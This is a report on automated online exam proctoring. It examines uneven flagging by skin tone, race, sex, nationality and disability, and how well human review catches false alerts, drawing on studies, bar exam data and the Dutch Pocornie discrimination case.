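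These categories don't match exactly. A New York investigation may have required more evidence than a California notice, which formally only invited a reply. Still, a nineteenfold difference between two states with the same software is hard to attribute to the candidates. Looser rules in New York about what people could bring to their desks probably don't explain it either, since the New York State Board of Law Examiners' *FAQs for October 5-6, 2020 Remote Exam in New York* (2020) prohibited notes, books, phones and writing utensils.

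Greg Sarab, whose company Extegrity also makes bar exam software, offered a simpler explanation. Each state sets its own rules of conduct, so one may ignore a glance away from the screen that another treats as a possible violation. California had a rule about the position of a candidate's face, so a reviewer could confirm a violation from that ambiguous clue alone, without any evidence of cheating. Sarab had withdrawn his company from the October exam because he doubted that the remote proctoring requirement was workable. He argued that states sharing the Uniform Bar Exam should agree on which flags count as suspicious. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes that exam, left the matter to each state.

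New York's low number doesn't mean the software worked better there. ABA Journal's *With criticisms of the NCBE, New York bar group suggests state create* reports that a task force of the state's bar association later criticized the software for inaccurately flagging tests and failing to recognize some test-takers of color. Without the number of flags, nobody can compare the software's error rates in the two states. The number of candidates who had to answer for a flag can be compared, and New York kept that number very small.

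### Who answered for the flags

ExamSoft said that its clients make the decisions. A company representative told the ABA Journal that it "never sets rules regarding what constitutes a violation." Vos wrote in *Responding to Senators* that people at the institutions always make the final determination. He was replying to six US senators who had asked about wrongful accusations, particularly against students of color and students with disabilities. ExamSoft told them it had looked for systemic problems related to race or gender and found none.

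ExamSoft was right that California chose its own rules and penalties, but someone also had to decide which sounds and movements the software would flag. ExamSoft said only that it shared the "basic parameters" with clients. It gave no error rates that the State Bar could have used to predict the 3,190 flags, and the State Bar had told applicants that human review would be enough to correct mistakes. The candidate had to hire a lawyer, while each organization could therefore point to the other's part in the process.

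Officials in California and New York planned no major changes for the next remote exam in February 2021. California promised more realistic practice tests and clearer notices. Lanham's *State Bar Concludes Investigation on July 2021 Bar Exam Technological Issues* reports that nearly 31 percent of California's test-takers had technical problems with ExamSoft's software in July 2021, and that 158 lost time or content. The State Bar then planned to return to in-person testing in February 2022.

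A later account is less favorable to the software than anything officials said at the time. In the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar's head of admissions recalls that staff had to review thousands of recordings after the three exams held with ExamSoft. The office concluded that the technology "was not adequate to ensure the integrity of the exam" and was unwilling to use it again in 2025. This is one official's explanation, given years later, and the auditor did not test the software. It is also unclear whether the main complaint was missed cheating, false flags or the work of sorting through them. When the State Bar returned to remote testing in February 2025, it hired Meazure Learning instead, and that exam failed so badly that the legislature ordered the audit.

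## The Louisville study: flags by skin tone, race and sex

California disclosed how many bar candidates its software flagged, but not whether it flagged some groups more than others. Researchers at the University of Louisville could check this for their own students because they had both the software's reports and the university's records. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined Respondus Monitor's reports on about 357 students from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses in fall 2020. On average, students with darker skin received about five times as many flags as students with lighter skin.

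### From a missed face to a high score

Automated proctoring relies heavily on face detection, which checks whether a face is in the picture, whereas face recognition checks whose face it is. Detection software cannot distinguish an empty chair from a face it has missed. In a letter to six US senators, Proctorio (2021) said that it flags a student's possible departure from the room when it "cannot detect any face in the picture."

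Respondus Monitor's "missing from frame" flag works in a similar way, and its "low facial detection" flag marks students whose faces the software can't find for a significant part of the exam. Flags raise the priority score, so a student whose face the software keeps losing can end up near the top of the instructor's review list even if they sit still. If the instructor has turned on face detection alerts, the software also interrupts the student when it loses their face.

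### How the researchers classified skin tone

Respondus Monitor photographs each student before the exam. A trained researcher compared the forehead, cheeks and skin under the nose in each photograph with an expanded version of the Fitzpatrick scale, a skin color chart with six categories. The expanded version has several shades in each category because critics had found the original too coarse for darker skin. In the study, the categories ran from 1 (darkest) to 6 (lightest).

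A second researcher rated 40 of the photographs, chosen at random. The two raters picked the same category for only 47 percent of them, but were within one category of each other for 97.5 percent. Since the exact ratings were unreliable, the team merged the six categories into three groups: darker (41 students), medium (187) and lighter (129). Most of the disagreements were between categories 3 and 4, so putting both in the medium group resolved them.

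Poor lighting could also produce some of the association between skin tone and flags, because a dim room can make skin look darker in photographs and make a face harder to detect. The study's comparison by race avoids this problem because students reported their own race, and its result is in the same direction.

### Flags, flagged time and face detection

| Average per student | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
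|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |

In a one-hour exam, these percentages would mean about four and a half minutes of flagged time for a student with darker skin and less than one minute for a student with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags account for about four fifths of the difference in total flags between the two groups, so the gap comes mainly from face detection, not from noise or a second person in the room.

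The software gave 82 percent of students a low priority score, 5 percent a medium score and 13 percent a high one. Students with darker skin were significantly more likely than other students to have a medium or high score. Among racial groups, the only significant differences were between Black and White students. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and White students for 0.85 minutes.

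A few extreme sessions can distort averages like these. At least one recording had 57 flags, and one such student in a group of 41 would raise the group's average by about 1.4. But the researchers used statistical tests that compare students' ranks rather than averages, and still found significant differences in flags between all three skin tone groups.

### Women with darker skin

Men and women did not differ significantly on most measures. The software detected men's faces slightly less often, although earlier research on face analysis had generally found more errors for women.

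The differences were larger when the researchers considered sex and skin tone together. The 24 women with darker skin received 4.36 times as many flags as women with medium skin and 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues concluded that women with the darkest skin faced the most bias, much more than men with similar skin.

The evidence comparing women with darker skin to other women is stronger than the evidence comparing them to men. Only 17 men were in the darker-skin group, so the lack of significant results for them doesn't show that the software treated them fairly. It detected their faces 81 percent of the time, against 78 percent for women with darker skin. These women also had significantly more flags for internet interruptions than any other group, which may have added to their total flags.

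### Did the students behave differently?

Students with darker skin might have received more flags because they cheated more, moved around more or worked in noisier rooms. To check, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They looked for signs of cheating, such as a second screen or repeated glances off camera, and noted noise, movement, lighting and the type of computer.

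The researchers found no significant differences between groups in apparent cheating, noise or movement. Students with darker or medium skin had the light behind or beside them slightly more often, while students with lighter skin more often had it in front. However, lighting did not differ significantly between Black and White students, even though the software detected Black students' faces less often. Lighting direction was also not significantly related to flags across the whole sample.

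In the data the researchers had, internet problems explain little of the gap in flags. Students with darker skin had slightly more interruptions, but no more flags for a reduced frame rate. But the slowest connections often produced no video, so the study left out students most likely to have trouble.

These checks make it unlikely that behavior explains the differences in flags, but they don't rule it out. The researchers recorded whether a student left the frame, not how many times, so they could not compare their observations directly with the number of flags. They could also see the student's skin tone while judging the behavior. Only 12 recordings showed possible cheating, none of them of a Black student, and that is too few to compare cheating rates reliably.

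Those 12 recordings also provide a rough test of the priority score. Eight had low scores, two medium and two high. The median flagged time was under 14 seconds. An instructor who watched only the medium and high sessions would have missed two thirds of the students who looked as if they might be cheating. With only 12 cases, the exact 95 percent interval for the share rated medium or high runs from about 10 to 65 percent. Nobody knows whether these students really cheated. Still, the result is similar to Twente's, where only one of six known cheaters ranked in the top fifth.

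### What the study could not measure

The study covers one product in one term at one university. Its statistical tests compared groups without adjusting for course. If students with darker skin were concentrated in a course with stricter software settings, those settings could explain some of the gap.

Respondus has changed the software since then. Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* describes a prompt telling students to tilt the camera when their face is partly out of frame, and claims that the software can now find faces in very dark rooms. These changes could have narrowed the gap, but confirming that would require a new comparison by skin tone.

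The researchers also had no data on what instructors did with the flags. A university office reported that the software was never the main basis for a formal cheating case and provided supporting evidence in only three. But instructors told the researchers that they often used the software as their main way of spotting cheating and rarely reported what they found. The formal record could therefore miss students who faced an informal accusation or a lower grade. Reviewers could correct the software's errors or add biases of their own, a possibility that Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, tested with a different exam program.

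Proctoring companies recommend better lighting. Kwapisz and colleagues cite reports of Black and Afro-Latina students shining bright lights on their faces, which caused discomfort and disrupted their exams. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that asking only darker-skinned students to add lights reminds them that the software treats them differently. They argue that this could also hurt the students' performance through stereotype threat, the anxiety of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group, although the study did not measure performance. Telling instructors to check these students' recordings more carefully also subjects those students to more scrutiny than their classmates. The researchers suggest using the software to deter cheating or confirm an existing suspicion, not to screen every student.

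### Face recognition in Examplify

Burgess and colleagues found that ExamSoft's Examplify checks identity with face-api.js, a publicly available face recognition model. They tested the model on four research collections of photographs and measured how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person. Such a failure could keep an honest student out of an exam or get them flagged during it.

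The average failure rate was 11.47 percent, but it ranged from 0.66 percent in one collection to 22 percent in another. The average therefore depends heavily on which photographs the researchers chose, and it isn't an estimate of how many bar candidates had trouble. The team compared failure rates by race in three of the collections, leaving out the fourth because it had too few people of some races:

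| Failure to match the same person | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LFWA+ | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| VGGFace2 | 20% | 13% | 14% |

The model failed less often for Black people than for White people in MORPH-II, a collection of government photographs taken under fairly controlled conditions. The other two collections contain everyday pictures with more varied lighting and poses. The model failed far more often on these, and its failure rate was higher for Black people, by one percentage point in LFWA+ and seven in VGGFace2. A test on well-lit, carefully posed photographs could therefore miss a disparity that appears in students' homes.

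The model had a low failure rate on MORPH-II, but when the researchers showed it pictures of two different people from that collection, it accepted them as the same person 21 percent of the time. A vendor can reduce wrongful rejections by accepting looser matches, but this makes it easier for someone else to take the exam in a student's place.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports that when Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, tried to start a practice bar exam, Examplify failed to identify his face and displayed a message attributing the failure to poor lighting. Adding more light didn't help, and neither did moving to the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment.

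Burgess and colleagues say the initial identity check could stop a student from starting the exam. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, ExamSoft told the senators that a student could take the exam anyway and have a person verify their identity afterward. Even if that is right, a student whose face the software rejects starts the exam with their identity in doubt, and the human reviewer may presume the rejection was justified.

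### Why detection errors are unequal

Face-detection software learns from example pictures, so it may perform worse on kinds of faces that were rare in its training data. Lighting adds to the problem, because a camera that adjusts to a bright window may leave a dark face with little of the contrast between features that the software needs to find it. The University of Denver's *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology* attributes Respondus Monitor's trouble with darker skin mostly to lighting. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, written after a Dutch student complained of discrimination, concedes that detection depends on lighting but says this is true for every skin color. Both can be right, since the same bad lighting may cause more failures for darker faces.

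Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, found file names in Proctorio's browser extension identical to those of face detection models from OpenCV, a free software library. Satheesan tested the models on nearly 11,000 faces from a collection called FairFace, and they missed 57 percent of Black faces, 40 percent of White faces and 33 percent of Latino faces. A security researcher consulted by Motherboard reproduced the analysis.

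Proctorio rejects the test because FairFace includes children, cartoons and people hiding their faces, and contains no webcam pictures. It also says that Satheesan and a coauthor later called the work flawed because of the dataset. The objection is a good reason not to treat 57 percent as the failure rate in real exams, since a product that missed 40 percent of White faces would be almost unusable. But it doesn't explain why the models missed Black faces more often, unless faces were harder to detect in FairFace's pictures of Black people. Proctorio also didn't tell Motherboard whether it had adjusted the OpenCV models, so the results may not apply to the finished product.

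Proctoring software may also estimate where a student is looking, and recent research suggests that the accuracy of these estimates can also differ by race. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five research models that estimate gaze direction from ordinary pictures. They trained all five on the Gaze360 collection, in which only about 7 percent of the images show people they labeled "Afro-American." On that collection, the average error for this group was 10.7 to 12.3 degrees, depending on the model, compared with 9.8 to 10.7 degrees for people labeled Caucasian.

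For someone sitting 60 centimeters from a screen, an error of 10 degrees puts the estimated point of gaze about 11 centimeters from the real one. The racial gap adds only one or two centimeters to an error that is already large for everyone. On a second collection of pictures, the gap grew to as much as 4.4 degrees, although one model, which performed very badly there, had smaller errors for Black people. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these differences, because they treat many pictures of the same person as separate evidence.

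Akgül and colleagues then tried three standard ways of giving underrepresented groups more weight in training. None reduced the gaps consistently, and some made them worse. The researchers suggest that repeating pictures with poor contrast gives a model no new information about the eyes. If the same is true of proctoring software, a vendor would need to collect better pictures in realistic conditions, not just rebalance the ones it has. The study didn't test any proctoring products, so it can't show how often unequal gaze estimates lead to unequal flags. Gaze flags are also a problem for people whose medical conditions prevent them from looking steadily at a screen, even if the software measures their gaze accurately.

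### What vendors have tested and published

In its letter to the senators, Proctorio said it had not verified "a single instance" in which monitoring was less accurate because of skin tone, hairstyle or religious dress. It also argued that it couldn't have succeeded in countries such as Nigeria and India if its product had racial defects. Neither point shows how accurate the software is for different groups, because a student may not know that it failed to detect their face during the exam, and a product can sell well despite uneven error rates. Shayan Doroudi, an education researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Diverse that companies should actively look for such failures instead of relying on a lack of evidence.

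Proctorio also told the senators that it had hired BABL AI, an auditing company, to advise on the next version of its face detection and then audit it. Proctorio now says that its auditors "found no measurable bias" and offers the reports to current and prospective customers. Its public statements don't give the detection rates for each group, which readers need to judge that conclusion. If an auditor tested 200 people in each of two groups and the software missed four faces in one and eight in the other, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though one group had twice the failure rate.

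BABL AI did similar work for HackerRank, which sells skills tests to employers. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (Brown, 2024) presents BABL AI's opinion on HackerRank's bias testing. The auditors examined HackerRank's claims about that testing and the documents behind them. In an "independent audit" of this kind, the auditor checks a company's evidence but does not necessarily run new tests.

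Respondus says it systematically tests its algorithms for fairness by age, gender and skin tone. It offers a white paper on face detection based on Casual Conversations, a collection of more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 adults. Meta's researchers describe the collection in *Towards measuring fairness in AI* (2021). The videos cover a range of skin tones and lighting conditions, which makes them more suitable than FairFace for testing exam software. But face detection is only one step in the process, and the Louisville researchers measured the flags and priority scores that instructors saw.

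Honorlock says it doesn't analyze flags by race because it has no demographic information about students. Many other vendors may also lack this information, and collecting it would raise privacy concerns. Universities often already have it. Researchers at Louisville combined it with the software's ordinary reports, so other universities could run the same comparison without access to the vendor's code.

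## Human review of flags: ProctorU, the Duolingo English Test and disabled students

Vendors answer complaints about mistaken or unequal flags by saying that a person decides whether anyone cheated. Human review protects students only if someone watches the recording and can tell innocent behavior from cheating.

### ProctorU stops selling unreviewed flags

ProctorU's entry-level service, Record+, used to record an exam, flag suspicious moments and leave the university to check them. On May 24, 2021, the company announced that it would stop selling this kind of proctoring. Higher Ed Dive reported that a trained proctor would instead watch each exam live or review the recording afterward.

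In its announcement, ProctorU (2021) argued that relying on software alone made unfair accusations more likely and gave instructors too much work. It also said most instructors weren't doing that work. According to its data, schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11 percent of flagged sessions. An audit at the University of Iowa had found a similar figure, 14 percent.

ProctorU estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam taken by 150 students can take nine hours. That is less than four minutes per student, so an instructor who spent the full nine hours would still see only a small part of each recording. Some of that time would go to trivial flags, such as a barking dog or a student rubbing their eyes.

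Accounts of the 11 percent figure differ. ProctorU's chief executive, writing in Times Higher Education, described it as the share of recorded sessions that anyone reviewed. In that case, most of the flagged sessions could have been reviewed. EFF quoted a version saying that about 10 percent of faculty members watched the videos of flagged students, which would mean that students of the other 90 percent had no human review. The announcement's version is probably right, since ProctorU's founder, Jarrod Morgan, later gave a reporter the same figure for videos of flagged behavior.

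The figure doesn't show that instructors had been punishing students based on the software's flags alone "perhaps the majority of the time," as EFF concluded. An instructor who never opens a flag may also never act on it, and ProctorU's chief executive complained of "record-and-ignore" proctoring. If instructors ignored the flags, students would be safe from false accusations, but the university would be recording them for very little benefit.

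EFF's criticism of the vendors is more convincing. They advertised software that could detect cheating, and when critics pointed to its errors, they replied that instructors made the decisions. ProctorU's data showed that instructors usually skipped the check this defense relied on. EFF asked every company to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. It also warned that instructors might trust a flag more, and check it less, once a vendor's employee had approved it.

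The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met* (2022) describes the system that replaced unreviewed flags. ProctorU had about 1,300 proctors, most of them contractors in countries with cheaper labor, and administered four million exams in 2021. That is roughly 3,100 exams per proctor, or 12 every working day, which leaves little time to watch each one in full. The College Post reported that ProctorU promised each proctor more than six weeks of training.

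Morgan said proctors would confirm a breach only if they had solid evidence that someone was getting help. ProctorU analyzed three million of the exams and found misconduct in about 7 percent. This is the company's own count, not the number of cases that universities upheld, so it can't show how often the proctors were right.

### Fake alerts on the Duolingo English Test

ProctorU's chief executive also said that "people can tell when someone is trying to be dishonest." Researchers at Duolingo, the language-learning company, have tested how accurately trained proctors judge this when software gives them a false alert. The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that many people take at home to apply to universities abroad. Proctors review a recording of each test and any software alerts, then make the final decision.

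One alert is for copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. The software measures how long the test taker presses each key and the gaps between keystrokes. Duolingo estimates that, at the setting used in the experiment, the software flags about 1 percent of people who aren't copying. Proctors are supposed to treat the alert as a reason to look for other evidence in the video.

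Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake copy-typing alerts to 170 randomly chosen sessions and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The software had not flagged any of these sessions for copy-typing, and earlier proctors had found no misconduct. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't harm them.

The proctors rejected only 50 percent of the fake alerts. Duolingo then revised its guidelines, which had listed irregular typing patterns, body movements and eye movements as signs of copy-typing. It removed typing patterns, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behavior in the video. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 other sessions, proctors rejected 71 percent of the fake alerts.

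The researchers estimated these rates with a logistic mixed-effects model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X + u

Here *p* is the probability that a proctor rejects a fake alert, and *X* is 0 under the old guidelines and 1 under the new ones. Because each proctor judged several alerts, the term *u* allows for some proctors being stricter than others. The estimate of β₁ was 0.88 (p = .001), so the odds of rejection were about 2.4 times as high under the new guidelines.

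Accepting a fake alert is an example of anchoring, in which an initial piece of information pulls a person's later judgment toward it. Other proctors had cleared the same recordings when no alert was attached. Proctors sometimes disagree even without an alert, but that is unlikely to explain opposite decisions in half the cases. The old guidelines probably made anchoring easier, because nearly everyone moves their eyes and body while typing, and a proctor who expects to find copying can treat these movements as confirmation.

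Under the new guidelines, proctors also rejected 13 percent of genuine alerts, meaning those the software had really produced, up from 9 percent. Nobody knows how many of these test takers were copying, so proctors may have missed more cheating, cleared more innocent people, or both. Something other than the guidelines may also have changed in the roughly five months between the two rounds.

Even imperfect review can make accusations more reliable. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test takers copy-type, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 99 innocent people. Without review, 45 percent of the alerts would be correct. If proctors upheld all the correct alerts and half of the false ones, 62 percent of the upheld alerts would be correct. If they instead rejected false alerts at the rate under the new guidelines, the share would rise to 74 percent, but more than a quarter of the people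 whom trained proctors judged to be cheating would still be innocent.

Real false alerts may be harder to reject than the fake ones in the experiment. The fake alerts were for sessions that the software had scored very low for copy-typing, but someone it flags by mistake may really type in an unusual way.

### Nationality and the benefit of the doubt

Proctors were much more willing to reject a fake alert for some nationalities than for others. The table gives the model's estimates, with the number of test takers in brackets:

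| Test taker's nationality | Rejected, old guidelines | Rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 68% (25) | 87% (30) |
| Chinese | 18% (28) | 71% (17) |
| Indian | 40% (15) | 58% (19) |

Under the old guidelines, the odds that a proctor would reject a fake alert were about one-ninth as high for Chinese test takers as for the Western group (β = −2.23, p < .001). Under the new ones, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was significant (β = −1.55, p = .029). The groups were too small for the experiment to show that the new guidelines treated Chinese test takers equally.

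An earlier Duolingo study, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, suggests a possible reason. Belzak and colleagues examined whether the gender, age and nationality of proctors and test takers affected decisions about rule violations. Gender and age made no difference, but proctors appeared less likely to find violations by test takers of a similar nationality to their own and more likely to find them by others. In the fake-alert experiment, 70 percent of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe and 13 percent from Asia, so such a bias would put Chinese and Indian test takers at a disadvantage.

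The fake-alert analysis didn't compare proctors of different nationalities, so it can't confirm this explanation. The groups might also have differed in something visible in the recordings, such as how often people looked down at the keyboard. The earlier study found tentative signs that proctors were less biased when they relied on AI signals than when they relied on their own judgment alone. But every proctor in the later experiment had an AI alert and the gap between nationalities was still large, which is a reason for caution about the earlier finding.

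All the researchers have ties to Duolingo, which owns the test. The three who ran the fake-alert experiment work for the company, and the exam's blog, *Test Center*, publishes articles by Jill Burstein and Alina von Davier, who wrote the earlier paper with Belzak. Duolingo benefits if universities believe the test is secure and fair. However, the finding that its own proctors accepted half of the fake alerts reflects badly on the company, and outsiders would have needed Duolingo's help to plant alerts in the proctors' work.

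### Disabled students and the fear of a flag

Duolingo's guidelines told proctors to look for unusual body and eye movements, but such movements are normal for some disabled students. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 American college students who had official accommodations for exams and had taken a proctored online exam in the previous two years. They recruited five at their own university and the rest through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Fifteen had a mental health or psychological disability, seven a learning disability and seven a physical one, and many had more than one.

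The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, which involves labeling interview passages, developing broader themes from them, and examining how the researchers' own views affect the interpretation. This method can show how students experience a flag and what they do to avoid one, but not how often software flags disabled students compared with others. The interviews also included no students without accommodations.

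One student with ADHD described trying to keep still and look straight ahead, which stimming made difficult. Anxiety about the proctor made the movements worse, and the student then worried about what the proctor was thinking. Another had already been flagged for stimming and for moving out of the camera's view. Anxiety can also make people fidget, shift their gaze and move their heads. Proctoring software detects these behaviors, so fear of being flagged can make a flag more likely.

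Trying to avoid suspicion distracts students from the exam. One student who bit her nails put up a sign to remind herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Another hurried so that the instructor would have less footage to review. Seven of the 16 students said that monitoring had hurt their concentration. Others could forget about the camera, and one valued remote exams because she had taken a quiz from the hospital.

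Restroom needs were a problem for some of the disabled students interviewed. One woman couldn't find a way to tell the proctor she needed to change a wet diaper, so she finished the exam in it. A draft directive from Ontario Tech University states that students may not leave the room during a final exam, even briefly, and that the system would flag leaving as suspicious. Some students had official permission to take breaks or move around, but a reviewer who doesn't know that will see only that they left their seat.

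Human review failed one student who used a screen magnifier. Clicking on the magnifier and leaning toward the screen kept producing flags, and a live proctor ended her exam when she reached the limit on flags. She had explained why she was moving, but the proctor replied that they were following procedure. When she was allowed to retake the exam, a different proctor flagged her less often. Her disability and equipment had not changed, so the outcome seems to have depended largely on the proctor.

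The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires organizations that give tests to provide timely accommodations to people with documented impairments, so that results "accurately reflect the individual's aptitude or achievement level." An exam that stops because a student uses a magnifier doesn't accurately measure either. But the remedies described in the interviews were informal. The magnifier user got a second attempt, and another student persuaded the disability office to exempt them from video monitoring. None of these accounts describes a complaint under the ADA.

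ProctorU told US senators that its trained proctors could distinguish disability-related behavior from attempts to break the rules, but EFF objected that the company didn't explain how it trained them to do so. EFF also reported that people with diabetes had trouble with restrictions on food and insulin during ExamSoft exams, and were essentially told they couldn't avoid being flagged. Such a flag does no harm if the reviewer knows about the diabetes and dismisses the flag. Otherwise, the student has to disclose a medical condition to answer an accusation.

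### A zero for looking down

In February 2022 a 17-year-old at Broward College in Florida took a biology exam monitored by Honorlock. A few days later her professor, whom she had never met, emailed to say that Honorlock had flagged her. The professor had reviewed the video and seen her "frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions." She received a zero, and the professor referred her to the dean.

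The student got to see a 50-second clip of the evidence, a rare opportunity according to The New York Times. It showed her reading four questions and apparently looking down after each one, once for as long as 10 seconds. The newspaper reviewed the clip and concluded that she could have been looking at notes, a phone or the table. She told the professor and the dean that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory.

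The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions." The zero stood and she received a warning on her record, but she still graduated that spring. The exam rules prohibited looking offscreen to read notes, but the clip didn't show whether she had any. Nobody outside the case can tell whether she cheated. She had a human review, access to some of the evidence and a meeting with the dean, and none of these could establish what she was looking at. She said she now tries "to become like a mannequin" during tests.

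Honorlock's spokeswoman said the company never identifies cheaters and that advising schools on how to respond to flags isn't its role. The same article reports that Honorlock's proctors caught the software mistaking faces in posters and photographs for other people in the room. A reviewer can resolve that kind of flag by seeing that the face is in a picture. But when the software flags a student for looking down, the reviewer sees the same ambiguous movement that the software detected and has no further information about its cause.

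The same problem arises when schools rely on computer logs instead of proctoring flags. Administrators at Dartmouth's medical school suspected students of cheating because records from Canvas, the course website, appeared to show that the students had opened class material during exams. Times Higher Education's *Universities overreacting to online cheating, experts warn* reports that some students said they had little time to respond and that the school suggested they could reduce their penalties by admitting guilt. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, and others warned that Canvas records were an unreliable way to identify cheating.

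An outside body can sometimes correct such decisions. OIA's *Academic misconduct* (2023) describes a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales. A university had accused a student of misconduct after log-in records showed the student had finished an online exam in under four minutes. Other students had admitted sharing questions in a WhatsApp group, but this student said academic staff had approved how they completed the exam. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, and EdCentral reports that the university had to apologize and pay £6,000 for "severe distress."

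### Which kinds of review work better

The best-supported change to the review process is a rule that proctors must find independent evidence before they uphold an alert. Duolingo's proctors rejected far more fake alerts after the company adopted such a rule. At Broward, it would have required evidence beyond the student's downward glances, such as visible notes or a match between her answers and a website.

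Monitoring the reviewers may also help. In a blog post about a peer-reviewed study, Duolingo reports that its proctors agreed less often on whether someone had looked away excessively than on whether they had plagiarized. The company checked every month how much proctors' decisions varied and retrained those who were out of line, for example by judging that too many people had looked away. By one measure, variation in decisions about looking away fell by more than half.

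Proctors can agree with each other and still be wrong, though, if they all accept the same false alert. Duolingo says that about 90 percent of proctors agreed with its automated plagiarism detector when it identified a case. The detector may usually be right, or the proctors may be deferring to it. The company also has several proctors judge the same test taker, but a second opinion is less useful if it starts from the same alert.

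Reviewers also get bored watching people sit exams, as the staff at Twente did. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes a tool meant to make the work less tedious. It plots an estimate of where a test taker was looking in each frame, and the proctor can select part of the plot to find the matching moments in the video. This could help a proctor notice someone looking repeatedly at one spot off the screen, though it can't show what is there. The boredom is well documented, but the extent to which it reduces accuracy over a shift is not.

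Other vendors could use fake alerts as a routine check on their reviewers. They would also need recordings of known cheating, because otherwise a proctor who rejected every alert would get a perfect score.

Such checks wouldn't give reviewers the context they need to judge a disabled student's movements. Kwapisz and colleagues recommend giving students a way to communicate their needs during the exam and designing proctoring software to work with accessibility tools, but they didn't test these ideas. Several of the students they interviewed didn't want proctors to know about their disabilities. A university could respect that by telling the reviewer which movements, breaks and tools it has approved, without revealing the diagnosis.

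## The VU Amsterdam complaint: proving discrimination by software

Whereas the Louisville researchers compared groups of students, Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, had to show that exam software had put her personally at a disadvantage because of her skin color. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed that it had and told the university to prove otherwise. Ten months later the Institute decided that the university had proved otherwise.

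### From failed logins to a formal complaint

VU held most of its exams online in 2020–21 and used Proctorio to supervise them. Before seeing the questions, students had to pass a webcam check that used a face detection algorithm to determine whether anyone was there. Pocornie said the check often failed to detect her and displayed "face not found" or "room too dark." She also said the software shut her out several times during an exam, and she had to log in again. According to NL Times' *Webcam exam software "discriminatory," doesn't recognize darker skin tones, says student*, Proctorio recognized her only after she pointed an extra light at her face.

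Pocornie recalls in *My fight against algorithmic bias* (2024) that she spent months looking for the right office to complain to. The university then refused to stop using the software. It had asked Proctorio, which denied any discrimination and cited a study it had commissioned from an outside party. VU also argued that other students had trouble logging in and that nobody else had complained about skin color. The lack of other complaints is weak evidence, because a student who reads "room too dark" may blame the lighting rather than the software.

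The Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch advocacy group, helped Pocornie take her case in July 2022 to the Institute, an independent, state-funded body that assesses discrimination complaints. Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf (2022), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, exchanged written parliamentary questions and answers about the case. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the education minister, passed on VU's assurance that it had investigated the complaint with great care. VU had told him that it could not establish discrimination, citing a confidential study by the software company. Dijkgraaf added that universities are themselves responsible for the software they buy.

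### The interim ruling and the burden of proof

A person who suspects discrimination rarely has the records that would prove it. European Union law therefore divides the burden of proof, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains. The claimant must first present enough evidence, statistical or otherwise, to establish a presumption of discrimination. The accused organization must then prove that it did not discriminate. Article 10 of the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act contains the same rule.

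The law also distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, while indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Neither form requires intent to discriminate. Proctorio applied the same webcam check to everyone, so a complaint like Pocornie's fits the indirect form better. An organization can defend indirect discrimination if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

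The Institute published its interim ruling on December 9, 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translation of the Institute's press release, explains the reasoning. Pocornie and the university agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. Academic research showed face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. These facts did not prove that her skin color had caused her problems. But she had no effective way to examine how the software worked, and the EU's Court of Justice had allowed claimants in that position to rely on more general data.

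The Institute explained its reasoning more broadly in its *Evaluatie gelijkebehandelingswetgeving 2017-2022* (2023), a review of Dutch equal treatment law. It considers it necessary to read the presumption generously for algorithms because the person being monitored cannot see how the system reaches its decisions. Otherwise a vendor could defeat most complaints by keeping its software secret.

VU's first defense did not meet the burden of proof. The study Proctorio had commissioned was not public, so outsiders could not check it. VU reviewed its log data and said Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble, but the data did not adequately compare her with other students. Erasmus Magazine, a university news outlet in Rotterdam, reported that VU had supplied no information on other students' average login times. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence.

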